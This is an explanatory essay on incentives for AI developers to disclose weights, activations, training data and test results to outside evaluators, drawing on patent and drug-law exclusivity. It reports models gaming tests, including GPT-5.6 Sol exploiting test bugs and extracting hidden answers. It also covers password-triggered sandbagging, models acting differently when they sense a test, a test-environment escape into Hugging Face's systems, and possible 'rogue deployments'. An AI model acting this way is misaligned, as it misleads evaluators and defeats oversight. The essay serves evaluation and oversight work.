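# Designing incentives for AI developers to disclose model internals to evaluators

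## Model internals, evaluators and the idea of a disclosure bargain

In a disclosure bargain, a company shows information it could keep secret and receives a legal or commercial benefit in return. The patent is the oldest familiar example. An inventor publishes how an invention works and gets a temporary monopoly on it. Drug law has a more elaborate version. In 1984 the US Congress gave companies that test new medicines extra time without competitors, and promised in the same statute that the public would see the test data. The companies that build the most capable AI systems, like drug makers, hold most of the evidence about whether their products are safe, so a similar trade might get some of that evidence to people who can judge it.

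A developer may release a model and report that its tests found no serious danger. The evidence needed to check that claim includes the model itself, the data it learned from and any tests that went badly, all of which are held on the developer's own servers. Miles Brundage spent seven years at OpenAI and now runs a nonprofit that argues for outside audits. In an interview with Kahn (2026), *Former OpenAI policy chief creates nonprofit institute, calls for independent safety audits*, he complains that the companies "kind of write their own rules" about working with outside experts. As a result, the public and policymakers know little about how developers build, safeguard and evaluate most advanced models, and least of all about models used only in-house, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026).

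Full public disclosure is probably the wrong solution. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) object to companies "checking their own homework", but they also think that many safety details are legitimately confidential and take an expert to interpret. They would rather have an independent auditor see the private material and publish a conclusion. Developers would still need a reason to give the auditor access.

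### What a developer holds

Model internals are what a developer holds and a user cannot see: weights, activations, training data, training methods and unpublished evaluation results.

A model's weights are the numbers that training adjusts, and a large model has many billions of them. Anyone with a copy can run the model. *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (Bucknall, Trager and Osborne, 2025) puts the cost of training a leading model at tens of millions of dollars, on 2024 figures, so developers have good reason to guard the weights. Evaluators want to work on the weights to find out what a model can do when it doesn't refuse. If a model declines to explain how to grow a dangerous virus, an outsider cannot easily tell whether it is unable to explain or has only been trained to refuse. An evaluator who can fine-tune the model (train it a little further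 on chosen examples) can remove the refusals and test what it can do. The evaluator can do this while the weights stay on the developer's servers.

Activations are the intermediate numbers a model computes while it works on a particular input. They can show things that the model's text does not. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, looked for signs in the activations of its model Mythos Preview that the model had recognized it was being tested. Apollo Research's *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access* (2026) reports that such recognition appeared in the activations at a rate of 6.5% where the model had not mentioned it, compared with 0.8% in its written reasoning. The gap matters because models can behave better when they think someone is testing them. To measure this effect, Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, edited the written reasoning of OpenAI's 2025 model o3.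 Removing remarks about being in a test raised the rate of covert misbehavior from 13.2% to 24.2%, and adding such remarks lowered it from 24.5% to 18.6%. An evaluator who could read only Mythos Preview's text would have seen only the 0.8%, while Anthropic could find the rest because it had access to the activations.

Training data can help evaluators tell whether a model worked out an impressive result or memorized it. Bucknall and colleagues give the example of a unicorn that the 2023 model GPT-4 drew in TikZ, a language for making diagrams in code. People post TikZ animals online, in collections that may well have been in the training set, so the drawing may not be evidence of reasoning. The distinction also matters for dangerous abilities, because a model that has memorized a few answers poses a different risk from one that can work out new ones. Developers say very little about their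 training data. Stanford CRFM's *OpenAI Transparency Report*, part of a university index of company openness, gave OpenAI zero for disclosure of how it acquires data for o3 and a sister model. OpenAI had provided one sentence listing public internet data, data from partners, and data from users and trainers.

Training methods cover the model's architecture and the procedures that shape its behavior. They matter to an evaluator because training can reward the wrong thing. A model that earns reward whenever its code passes a check may learn to tamper with the check. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) cites a measurement showing that the rate of o3's written remarks about being in an evaluation rose from 2% to over 20% during one phase of training by reward. An evaluator who receives only the finished model sees the final rate and cannot tell what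 raised it. Worse, the finished model may show no visible trace of behavior that an evaluator could have caught halfway through training.

Developers could also disclose their own evaluation results in full. A developer might test a model with its safety filters switched on and report only that score, which makes the model look safer than it will be once somebody gets round the filters. Full test reports would expose this. Evaluators have sometimes received much less. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, note a case in which OpenAI assured METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI models can do, that METR's findings did not contradict the company's internal results, but did not share those results.

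### Who the evaluators are and how they get in

An evaluator is an outside body that tests a model or audits its developer. Some are government institutes, such as the UK's AI Security Institute and the US Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Others are nonprofits like METR, or firms that sell testing. Even the government institutes rely on agreements with developers. In May 2026, Google, Microsoft and xAI agreed to give the US center early access to their models, joining OpenAI and Anthropic, according to Claims Journal's *Google, Microsoft to Give US Agency Early Access to AI Models* (2026). A few laws now call for some outside review, such as an Illinois requirement that large developers hire an independent auditor every year, but most access still depends on developers' voluntary agreements.

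A survey of the field as of December 2025 by Brundage and colleagues found that most evaluators had the same access as any user and a select few had more. The terms were tailored to each contract, confidential and rarely visible even to regulators. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) reprints excerpts from its contracts. Evaluators sign nondisclosure agreements and must get the company's written approval before they publish. The confidential material includes what the evaluator learns, the evaluator's own findings and the terms of the contract. Under one excerpt, the duty of confidentiality ends after two years, except for trade secrets, which stay covered for as long as they remain secret. OpenAI offers to pay its evaluators and says that payment never depends on the result, but the power to approve publications still gives a company a good deal of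 influence over what the public hears.

Evaluators gained deeper access in 2026, though unevenly. In March, one METR employee spent three weeks at Anthropic attacking the systems that monitor the company's own AI agents, and found several previously unknown vulnerabilities. That summer, after OpenAI models escaped a test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, METR and the research group Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI investigating, but could not query the model involved. The chief executives of Anthropic and OpenAI then promised to host outside evaluators with access like an employee's, and on November 16 OpenAI announced its first four partners.

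*OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) welcomed the choice of partners but judged that the program did not meet the promise. Safety researchers who spoke to NPR for *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) thought the same. The restrictions on Apollo Research suggest why. Its staff may talk to OpenAI employees, but may publish what they learn from them only if OpenAI formally attests to it or they can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to attest, Apollo may say so.

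### Secrets, patents and exclusivity

Three legal tools bear on what a developer gives up by showing its internals.

A trade secret is commercially valuable information that the law protects only while its owner keeps it secret. Protection requires no registration and has no expiry date. Under the usual test, as set out in *Private Accountability in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), the information must not be common knowledge, it must be worth money because others lack it, and the owner must take reasonable precautions to keep it secret. Secrecy became the default for algorithms partly because copyright and patents fit them poorly. Companies also claim trade secrecy for information that might fail the test, so a developer's claim does not prove that disclosure would harm it much.

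A patent requires the inventor to publish a description of the invention. In return, the inventor gets the right to stop others from making, using or selling it, normally until 20 years after filing.

Regulatory exclusivity is a fixed period in which a regulator may not approve certain competing products, whether or not a patent exists. Under one form, data exclusivity, rivals may not rely on the first company's test data to win approval for their own versions. They may still run their own trials, but this is usually too expensive to be worthwhile. The company earns exclusivity by producing evidence about a product, even if the product is not a new invention under patent law. Exclusivity is therefore a closer model than a patent for rewarding AI safety evidence.

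### Three audiences

What a disclosure costs the developer depends heavily on who receives it.

Developers lose the least by disclosing to an evaluator or regulator who is bound to confidentiality. Sharing information under a nondisclosure agreement is compatible with taking reasonable precautions to protect it, so it remains a trade secret. However, Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues think leaks are possible, though unlikely, and point out that an evaluator who works for several developers may unintentionally carry know-how from one to another. Supervising visitors also takes staff time. Developers may also worry that visitors working on site will discover something improper, and that a court will later force its disclosure.

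If disclosed internals reach competitors, the developer could lose its lead. Bucknall and colleagues cite an estimate that better algorithms halve the computing power needed for a given level of performance about every eight months. A rival that could read another company's methods would get some of that progress without doing the research. OpenAI gave "the competitive landscape" as a reason for leaving the architecture out of its GPT-4 report. The risk depends heavily on what is disclosed. A training recipe would be very valuable to a rival, while a list of failed safety tests would probably be much less useful, except in sales pitches.

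Public disclosure reaches attackers, journalists and potential litigants as well as competitors. Details of a model's safeguards help anyone trying to get past them. Details of its training data may help an author who is suing over copyright, and Bucknall and colleagues list protection from such suits among the reasons developers keep datasets private. A bargain modeled on drug law would offer developers a period without competitors, which could make up for a lost lead but would not protect them from lawsuits. A developer mainly worried about lawsuits would turn the offer down.

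The consequences of disclosing a full breakdown of a training set depend on who sees it. Showing it to an evaluator in a locked room takes some staff time and carries a small risk of a leak. A rival who obtained it would learn how the developer selects and filters data. Publishing it would give rivals the same information and invite litigation, but only publication lets researchers whom the developer did not choose check the work. Brundage and colleagues propose a compromise in which boards, executives and in some cases regulators get the full audit report and everyone else gets a summary or a redacted version.

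### The five parts of a bargain

Any disclosure bargain has to answer five questions. The patent answers all of them, so it makes a convenient illustration.

1. What does the company show? A patent applicant must describe the invention well enough for a skilled person to make and use it.
2. To whom? To everyone, because patent offices publish the description.
3. What does the company get? The right to exclude others for a limited time.
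4. What triggers the payment? The grant of the patent, which comes after an examiner has read the description.
5. What happens on default? A court can void the patent if the description turns out to be inadequate.

The AI access deals of 2026 seem limited by comparison. The best documented is a six-week pilot at OpenAI by the nonprofit research lab Transluce, which set out the terms in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*. The terms are fairly detailed on the first two questions. From early December, OpenAI-approved Transluce staff may use a handful of models, including at least one unreleased model, and see the models' raw written reasoning. They may also read selected internal alignment tests, safety documentation and a large number of transcripts. A safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board receives the complete findings. The public report excludes results on internal-only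 models, and OpenAI may request redactions.

The answers to the other three questions are much weaker. OpenAI covers computing and equipment, but Transluce takes no money from it, and nobody pays OpenAI either. OpenAI's reward is presumably credibility with customers, governments and critics. It gained some of that credibility from the announcement in November, weeks before any evaluator had seen anything, so that part did not depend on providing access. If OpenAI refuses a request for access, Transluce can appeal to executives and to the board committee, and can tell the public what it asked for and did not get. The terms Transluce describes include no penalty beyond that embarrassment. This may be enough while a developer wants to look cooperative, but it gives a developer little reason to reveal something it has found and would rather not show.

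Drug law offers a much larger reward and ties it to regulatory approval, which a company needs before it can sell a new medicine. A rival also needs approval to sell a copy, so the regulator can reward the first company by making the rival wait. US law requires no such approval for AI models. Whether the drug bargain could work for AI therefore depends on whether lawmakers can find another step at which to make rivals wait, or another reward that developers want as much. It also depends on whether the evidence developers disclose in return would reach anyone beyond the regulator.

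## What evaluators need to see and how it can be shown to them safely

A disclosure bargain has to specify what the developer shows, which can range from a chat window to most of the company's files. Deeper access lets an evaluator establish more, but it usually exposes more of what the developer wants to keep secret. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues distinguish three depths of access to a model. Black-box access covers only inputs and outputs. Grey-box access adds a limited view of the internals, and white-box access lets the evaluator inspect and alter them freely. *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (2026) uses "grey-box" differently, to mean having the logs and instructions of a deployed system without any of the model's internals. Its typical black-box investigator is a regulator who arrives after an incident and can get deeper access only if the company cooperates.

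### Asking questions

An evaluator with black-box access can only write prompts and read the replies. This is enough to find dangerous abilities that a model shows readily. Failing to find any is much weaker evidence, because the evaluator can try only a tiny share of the possible prompts. If one prompt in 10,000 gets dangerous help from a model, an evaluator who tries 1,000 prompts at random has about a 90% chance of getting no dangerous help. Attackers have much longer to search, and they don't search at random.

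Testing a version of the model without its safeguards (trained refusals and separate filters) lets an evaluator measure roughly what the model could do for someone who got round them. Running the same tests on the normal version then shows how much protection the safeguards add. The evaluator still can't rule out sandbagging, in which a model deliberately performs below its ability.

Seeing a model's written reasoning helps evaluators judge whether it is underperforming on purpose. When METR tested OpenAI's GPT-5 in 2025, it had another AI review the model's reasoning. According to METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025), the review helped METR judge that GPT-5 was probably not doing this, and also caught many cases of cheating.

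Cheating caused more trouble in June 2026, when METR (2026) estimated the time horizon of GPT-5.6 Sol. A model's time horizon is the length of software task, measured in human working time, that it can complete with a 50% success rate. The model exploited bugs in the tests, and in one task it extracted hidden source code that revealed the expected answer. Counting those attempts as failures gave a time horizon of 11.3 hours. Counting them as successes gave more than 270 hours, and discarding them gave 71 hours, with a confidence interval of 13 to 11,400 hours. METR considered none of these figures robust. Anyone who received only one of them could not have known how much it depended on the treatment of cheating.

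Models may also learn to keep incriminating thoughts out of their reasoning. METR was reassured that GPT-5.6 Sol misbehaved fairly openly and that OpenAI had avoided training against the written reasoning, since such training could teach a model to conceal its intentions. If later models appear to misbehave less, METR will have to work out whether they have improved or become better at evading the monitors. METR thinks a conventional pre-release test cannot settle this, because the answer requires deep access to the developer's internal systems.

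Charnock and colleagues still count access to a version without safeguards, or to the model's reasoning, as black-box access. They count access to the probabilities a model assigns to each possible next word as grey-box access. Suppose a model picks the right answer to a multiple-choice question 30% of the time. An evaluator who asks 100 times gets an estimate with a standard error of about 4.6 percentage points, while one who sees the probabilities can get the 30% from a single query. The drawback for the developer is that outsiders can use these probabilities to work out details of the model's size and architecture.

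### Altering the model

An evaluator who can fine-tune a model can test for a capability without having to find the right prompt to elicit it. In *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities*, Che, Casper and colleagues (2025) measured how much difference this makes. They took a small open model from Meta, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, and used eight methods to make it forget biology that could help someone build a weapon. They saved eight versions per method and added one that other researchers had released, for a total of 65 models. They then tried to recover the knowledge with five attacks that used only prompts and six that altered the model's weights or activations.

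The original model scored 70% on a multiple-choice biology test. The version that best combined forgetting with general usefulness scored 26%, about the same as guessing. The best prompt attack raised this to 28%, and the best tampering attack raised it to 66%. An evaluator limited to prompts would have concluded that the knowledge was gone. The better of two fine-tuning methods did at least as well as the best prompt attack on 64 of the 65 models. The UK AI Security Institute also supplied prompt attacks that most of the researchers could not see in advance, and fine-tuning matched or beat those on 60 models. The fine-tuning used only 128 examples or fewer.

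The experiment covers one small model, and larger ones may behave differently. A developer could also object that fine-tuning recovers abilities that no customer could reach through prompts. That is a fair objection to using the result to forecast what users will do, but Che and colleagues present the result as a cautious estimate of the worst case. The objection fails if the weights are public or stolen, because then anyone who has them can fine-tune the model. *TamperBench* (2026) collects these attacks and the defenses against them in one toolkit, so that researchers can test different models in the same way.

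Fine-tuning is also useful against sandbagging, although the results are less clear. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025) set two teams against each other. One team prepared five models and trained two of them to underperform on certain tests unless the prompt contained a password. The other three were honest but had odd habits, such as overusing double negatives, to mislead the investigators. The second team had 160 person-hours to find the sandbaggers by reading transcripts, varying prompts and examining activations. It classified only one of the five models correctly, accusing all three honest models and missing one of the sandbaggers. With another 80 hours and permission to train the models, it found the sandbagger it had missed but still classified only two of the five correctly.

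Removing the underperformance was much easier than detecting it. Training on a single correct answer restored the full performance of the sandbagging models. The same training sometimes improved honest models too, so an improvement didn't prove that a model had been sandbagging. This may not matter to an evaluator who mainly wants to know how dangerous a model could be, since they can rely on the score after training. Taylor and colleagues warn that a password is an artificial cause of sandbagging, and that a model that underperforms in pursuit of its own goals might be harder to fix.

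### Reading the activations

White-box access lets an evaluator look for things that don't show up in a model's text or actions. In one encouraging case, Anthropic's readings of Mythos Preview's activations found many more signs that the model recognized it was being tested than its text did. Results from the controlled experiments are more mixed. In the sandbagging game, simple detectors trained on activations correctly pointed to deception in one of the sandbagging models across many tasks. But they also gave false alarms over the double negatives, and the investigators had trouble knowing when to trust them.

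Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026), in *AuditBench*, got better results from black-box tools than from white-box tools. They trained 56 models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviors, such as flattering users or secretly favoring a country, and trained them not to confess. An AI agent investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools and submitted ten guesses per attempt. With ordinary chat alone, it identified the behavior 35.5% of the time. The best tool, in which a second model wrote many varied openings for the target to complete, raised this to 58.0%. White-box tools helped somewhat on models that were easier to audit, raising the average from 40.2% to 46.9% in one group, but did little on the others. One white-box tool, which pushed the target's activations toward honesty, cut the agent's overall success rate to 22.3%.

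White-box access may still be useful despite this result. The investigator, Claude Haiku 4.5, was a fairly small model that often failed to use good evidence when a tool supplied it, and a skilled human might do better. The winning tool also needed a way to run the model outside the usual chat format, which an ordinary customer may not have. The black-box gains mostly disappeared on models that had learned their behavior from example conversations and then received the tougher of two kinds of training against confession, so neither approach helped much in the hardest cases.

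Together, the experiments support fine-tuning access most strongly. Fine-tuning shows an evaluator what a model could do if someone deliberately drew out its capabilities, and the weights can stay with the developer. Activation readings are promising, but evaluators don't yet know how to use them reliably, so an agreement that heavily rewarded developers for providing them today would be premature.

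### Records, staff and time

Evaluators cannot answer some questions by examining the model, such as whether the company followed its own rules before release. They need to read documents and talk to people to answer these.

A developer can share its internal test results at several levels of detail. It can answer yes or no when asked whether they conflict with the evaluator's findings. It can describe its methods, sample sizes and margins of error. Or it can hand over full reports and transcripts, which let the evaluator judge whether a low score came from a weak model or a weak test. For training data, it can disclose a list of excluded topics, the proportion of material on dangerous subjects, or a full breakdown that the evaluator can search. Such background can decide the outcome of an evaluation. METR's own measurements of GPT-5.6 Sol were so uncertain that it relied on benchmark scores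 OpenAI had shared, along with the long-term trend in AI progress, to conclude that the model's abilities were not far beyond those of its rivals.

Interviews let an evaluator compare written policy with what staff actually do. They may also bring up systems the evaluator would not have thought to ask about. Brundage and colleagues warn of "portfolio blindness", in which an audit finds a company's flagship product well controlled but misses a riskier model in use elsewhere. Records of how the company used its computing power can help reveal such models, but the evaluator still cannot be certain that the records are complete and the staff candid.

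All of this takes time, and evaluators have usually had little. Under the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, 20 business days is appropriate for most model evaluations. Charnock and colleagues report that outside evaluators had about a week with Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025. *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*, by miclchen, reports that METR had three weeks with GPT-5 and two with GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. SecureBio, a biosecurity group, tested GPT-5.5 from April 2 to April 9, 2026. In a week or two, evaluators can run tests they already have, but they can seldom design new ones or rerun those that failed.

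### Four levels of assurance

Brundage and colleagues combine these kinds of access into four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), which rate how much confidence an audit of the whole company deserves. Auditors trust most of what the company says at AAL-1, but at AAL-4 they assume it may be trying to cheat. The readiness estimates date from January 2026, and the cost estimates are very rough.

| Level | Typical access | Can detect | Can miss | Readiness | Cost |
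|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | A few weeks or months; several model versions, visible reasoning, switchable filters, some documents | Abilities that standard tests bring out; glaring gaps between policy and documents | Abilities that take skill to draw out; any deliberate concealment | Achievable now | $300,000–$600,000 |
| AAL-2, moderate | Months; grey-box access, samples of training logs and data, interviews across the company | Negligence; selective reporting of test results | Problems outside the samples; secret training runs; sophisticated fraud | Early to mid-2026, with investment | $1 million or more |
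| AAL-3, high | Several years; white-box access to all models, continuous monitoring, power to examine anything | Most concealment and major undisclosed training runs | Extremely sophisticated deception; compromised hardware | Uncertain, possibly early 2027 | Several million dollars a year |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous; tamper-evident logs, hardware checks, surprise inspections by independent teams | Deliberate deception, including fairly small hidden training runs | Entirely new ways of evading the checks | Uncertain, possibly late 2027 | Several million dollars a year |

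AAL-1 was the highest level in practice when Brundage and colleagues wrote, and they count METR's review of an earlier Anthropic risk report among the first examples. They recommend AAL-1 as a minimum for frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies. AAL-3 and AAL-4 were not yet technically or organizationally feasible, and even the 2027 dates assumed that large investments would begin soon.

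Nobody knows how to deliver AAL-3 today, so AAL-2 is a more realistic level to include in a bargain. The audit fee, at about a million dollars, would be small next to the tens of millions it costs to train a leading model, so it is unlikely to be what holds a developer back.

### What evaluators received in 2026

From February to March 2026, METR ran a pilot with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. According to METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), each company provided its most capable internal models, their raw reasoning, and non-public information about how it used and monitored AI internally. The *Progress Report March - June 2026* (2026) summarizes METR's conclusion that AI agents inside these companies plausibly had the ability and motive to start a small "rogue deployment", in which agents run on their own without people knowing. Testing public products could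 not have supported this conclusion.

For METR's June evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI supplied the final model, a version without safeguards, the raw reasoning and updated answers to a questionnaire. It also disclosed incidents in which the model had misbehaved inside the company. METR worked under a nondisclosure agreement, and OpenAI reviewed and approved METR's post about the evaluation. METR says the review was meant to catch confidential material and changed none of its conclusions. But OpenAI had the legal right to block conclusions that relied on non-public information, and METR tells readers not to treat the exercise as robust formal oversight.

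METR went further into Anthropic's records that autumn. Its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI was speeding up the company's research. METR was free to publish its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it was removing information that could help other developers move faster. METR had secured the right to disclose that there were redactions and whether its findings depended on them, so readers at least know how much they are taking on trust.

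The same visit let METR check Anthropic's own judgment. Anthropic showed METR a private version of the company's August risk report and extensive unpublished data. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models of July 15 was low. Despite the redaction rights, it also disagreed with the company in public, saying it was plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

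METR accepts no payment for this work, but it could lose other benefits that AI companies give it. Its *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* acknowledges that companies including OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI have given it access and free use of their models.

The government institutes have also had some deeper access. Brundage and colleagues mention pilots with the British and American institutes, and a small but growing number of government collaborations in which developers shared visible reasoning and internal documents. At the start of 2026, though, grey-box and white-box access remained highly limited for everyone. *If open source is to win, it must go public* (Tan, Vincent and colleagues, 2026) adds that a developer may monitor an evaluator's connection or cut it off, and that the evaluator often can't verify which version of the model it is using.

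### What the public can see

Public disclosure got worse while access for a few evaluators improved. The Foundation Model Transparency Index scores AI companies on 100 items of public information. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025), the third edition, gave 13 companies an average score of about 41, down from 58 in 2024 but up from 37 in 2023. IBM scored 95, the highest in the index's history, while xAI and Midjourney scored 14. Anthropic, Google, Amazon, OpenAI, DeepSeek, Meta and Alibaba were in a middle group that averaged 36.

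Some companies withdrew information they had once published, though part of the fall in scores may reflect a new set of questions and the addition of new companies. AI21 Labs, which still scored well, stopped disclosing the computing power and energy used for its model. Of the companies in both editions, Mistral lost 37 points, Meta 29 and OpenAI 14.

Companies disclosed least about their training data, their computing power, and how people use their models and what effects this has. They published more about safety tests, but often without enough detail for anyone to repeat them. No company adequately disclosed how much its training data overlapped with the tests it reported, so outsiders can't tell how much of a good score comes from memorization.

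The large developers Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI all ranked in the middle of the index. Wan and colleagues suggest that these companies want to avoid a conspicuously low score but gain little from a high one. If so, publishing scores may prevent the worst secrecy without getting the companies that matter most to disclose much more. The index measures only what the public can see, so a company with a low score could still disclose a lot to an evaluator in confidence.

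### Protecting both sides' secrets

Evaluators, like developers, have information to protect. If a developer sees an evaluator's questions, the questions may end up in the training data, and the next model will then do well because it has already seen them. Questions about weapons or hacking may also be dangerous in themselves. Bucknall and colleagues call this a mutual privacy problem, in which each side needs something that the other wants to keep private. They give the example of ARC-AGI, a set of reasoning puzzles. Its creators tested OpenAI's o3 only on a "semi-private" set because running the fully private one through OpenAI's servers would have risked exposing it.

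A reading room is the simplest way to show evaluators documents. The evaluator visits the developer's premises, reads on a machine the developer controls, and leaves without copies. Brundage and colleagues point to company mergers, where a "clean team" sees the other firm's confidential files but stays out of decisions in which that knowledge would create a conflict. An evaluation firm could likewise keep staff who have read one developer's training methods away from its work for that developer's rivals. The weakness of a reading room is that a visitor can easily remember a clever training trick, even though nobody can memorize billions of weights.

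For tests on the model, the developer can keep the weights on its own servers and let the evaluator send instructions over a controlled connection. The evaluator might supply examples, request fine-tuning on them and get back the altered model's answers. The developer can limit each account to what the evaluator needs, set an expiry date and log every action. This arrangement works with existing technology and would have been enough for most of the fine-tuning experiments. It protects the developer much better than the evaluator, because the evaluator's questions and training examples all pass through the developer's machines.

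### A secure enclave, step by step

A secure enclave could protect both. It is a sealed area of a computer where the hardware encrypts the memory, so even the machine's owner cannot read it. *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (Bicakci, 2026) presents a design for public agencies that score grant applications with a confidential model. Adapted to a safety test, the design would work roughly as follows.

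1. The developer and the evaluator agree on the program that will run the test and on what it may output. They record the program's hash, a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters the code.
2. The enclave loads the program. The processor signs a report that contains the hash of what it loaded and a random number that the evaluator has just supplied.
3. The evaluator checks that the signature traces back to the chip's manufacturer, that the hash matches the agreed one, and that the random number is the new one. The last check stops anyone from passing off an old report. The developer can run the same checks.
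4. The developer sends in the encrypted weights and the evaluator sends in the encrypted tests. Only the enclave can decrypt them.
5. The program runs the tests. The enclave signs a timestamped record that ties the results to hashes of the model and the tests.
6. The agreed results and the signed record leave the enclave. The weights and the test questions do not.

The signed record proves that a particular model took a particular test, but not that the test was any good or that customers use the same model.

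The agreed output is the most obvious place for a leak. If the program releases full answers, an evaluator could use them for distillation, and next-word probabilities would reveal still more. Releasing only a score prevents this but can ruin the evaluation. METR discovered that GPT-5.6 Sol was cheating only by looking at how it had passed its tests. Letting evaluators read a limited sample of transcripts inside a reading room might be a workable compromise. Bugs in the agreed program could also leak secrets, and both parties have to trust the chip maker.

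These evaluations mainly take engineering work and staff time. Both sides must inspect the program, and Charnock and colleagues note that existing enclave tools require everyone to be online at once. Microsoft already sells access to language models running in enclaves, so ordinary queries are becoming practical, but evaluation is less advanced. Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute have tried a mutually protected evaluation on Nvidia chips, using software from the nonprofit OpenMined, though only with small systems not in commercial use.

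Cryptography could in theory remove the need to trust the hardware. A zero-knowledge proof can show that a computation was correct without revealing the model or the data, and homomorphic encryption allows computing on data without decrypting it. Bicakci judges that, for models with tens of billions of parameters, the proofs still require too much computation to be practical and homomorphic encryption is too slow by several orders of magnitude.

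### The risk of weight theft

Weights are the most damaging thing a developer could lose. A thief could run the model without the company's filters or monitoring, and the results of Che and colleagues suggest that brief fine-tuning would remove much of the protection built into the model. The developer would also have no way to recall the stolen copy.

How much evaluators add to this risk depends on how they access the model. Sending them the weights would create another copy in an organization that probably has weaker security than the developer. Evaluators can instead fine-tune the model and read its activations on the developer's servers. Charnock and colleagues cite research in which outsiders reconstructed parts of a model from its outputs, so remote white-box access still carries some risk. But the full weights are a very large file, and a developer can limit how much data each session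 sends out.

Developers face this danger even without evaluators. Brundage and colleagues report that at least two leading AI companies have already had research secrets stolen, and suspect there are many more cases. A company may protect its public product well but its training systems or weight storage less well. An outside audit that covers security could find such a gap before a thief does, which would offset some of the risk of giving auditors access.

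## How drug law uses exclusivity to pay for information

Patents get drug makers to publish some of what they know, but usually before they know whether the drug works. Since the early 1980s, legislators have added other rewards, most of them forms of regulatory exclusivity.

### The patent bargain

The US Supreme Court often describes a patent as a bargain with the public, in which the inventor describes the invention in exchange for a temporary monopoly. This idea goes back to England in the 1770s. Without the offer of a monopoly, the inventor might keep the invention as a trade secret, and others might never learn how it works. Once the patent expires, anyone can use what the description has taught them.

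The public gets the information it is owed only if someone enforces disclosure. US patent applicants must describe the best way they know of carrying out the invention, but since 2011 courts have been unable to void a patent for failure to do so. *The Second Patent Bargain* (Morten, 2026) quotes another scholar calling the rule now "essentially toothless."

The bigger problem with medicines is that companies file for patents early, because a rival might otherwise file first. US courts accept that a compound can be useful enough to patent well before it is ready for human testing. As a result, a drug patent can explain how to make a substance but contain almost no reliable information about whether it is safe or effective. Applicants may even describe experiments they have not yet run.

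The answers come years later, from clinical trials. In *The Myths of Data Exclusivity*, the law professor Erika Lietzan says a full application to sell a new drug may cost more than $1 billion to prepare. The patent's 20-year term runs during the trials, so the patent loses value while the company gathers evidence. Patents also don't reward useful trials of old substances that nobody can patent any longer.

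### The exchange of 1984

In the early 1980s, brand-name drug companies in the US complained that testing and government review used up too much of their patent terms. Generic companies, which sell cheaper copies, complained that they often had to run their own trials. Since 1962, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had required makers of new drugs to prove that their products were both safe and effective. A company that wanted to copy one of these drugs generally had to prove both again, even after the patent had expired.

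In April 1984, a federal appeals court held in *Roche v. Bolar* that even testing a generic copy of a drug before its patent expired infringed the patent. Generic makers would have had to wait until expiry to start testing, giving the brand-name company extra time without competition.

Later that year, Congress dealt with all these complaints in the Drug Price Competition and Patent Term Restoration Act, usually called the Hatch-Waxman Act after its sponsors.

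Congress gave generic companies a much shorter application. They must show that their product has the same active ingredient as the original and that it is bioequivalent, meaning that the body absorbs the same amount at about the same rate. A small study can often establish bioequivalence. Generic companies don't have to repeat the original trials, because the FDA applies its earlier finding of safety and effectiveness to the copy. Lietzan estimates that an application may cost no more than a few million dollars. Congress also reversed the court's ruling, so generic companies can test their products before the patent expires. The first to challenge a patent on the original drug can earn 180 days before the FDA approves other generics that make a similar challenge.

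Brand-name companies received patent term extensions, new periods of regulatory exclusivity, and early warning of patent challenges. A brand-name company lists the patents on its drug in a public FDA register, the Orange Book. A generic company that wants to enter the market before a listed patent expires must notify its owner. If the owner sues within 45 days, the FDA generally cannot approve the generic for 30 months unless the generic company wins in court sooner.

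The register also rewards disclosure. A company that lists the patents it thinks cover its drug can get an automatic delay of its rivals. This reward has also encouraged companies to list too much. In 2023, the Federal Trade Commission challenged more than 100 listings that it considered improper. This suggests that when disclosures are rewarded, someone needs to check that they qualify.

The Act was supposed to give the public cheaper copies of drugs and, through section 104, access to the companies' safety and effectiveness data.

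### The main exclusivities

Exclusivity normally runs from the day the FDA approves the drug. It often overlaps with patents that would keep rivals out anyway, so it is worth most to a company whose patents are weak, about to expire or nonexistent. Congress created orphan drug exclusivity in 1983, pediatric exclusivity in 1997 and biologics exclusivity in 2010. It created the other two kinds in 1984.

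| Exclusivity | Length | What earns it | What rivals may not do |
|---|---|---|---|
| New chemical entity | 5 years | First approval of a drug whose active ingredient the FDA has never approved before | Apply to sell a version that relies on the first company's data (after 4 years, they may apply if they challenge a patent) |
| New clinical investigation | 3 years | New trials in people that the FDA needed in order to approve a change to a known drug, such as a new use | Win approval for a copy that includes the change by relying on the first company's data |
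| Orphan drug | 7 years | Approval for a rare disease, usually one that affects fewer than 200,000 Americans | Win approval for the same drug for the protected use, even with their own trials |
| Biologic | 12 years | First approval of a medicine made from living material, such as an antibody | Win approval for a close copy that relies on the original (they may not apply at all for 4 years) |
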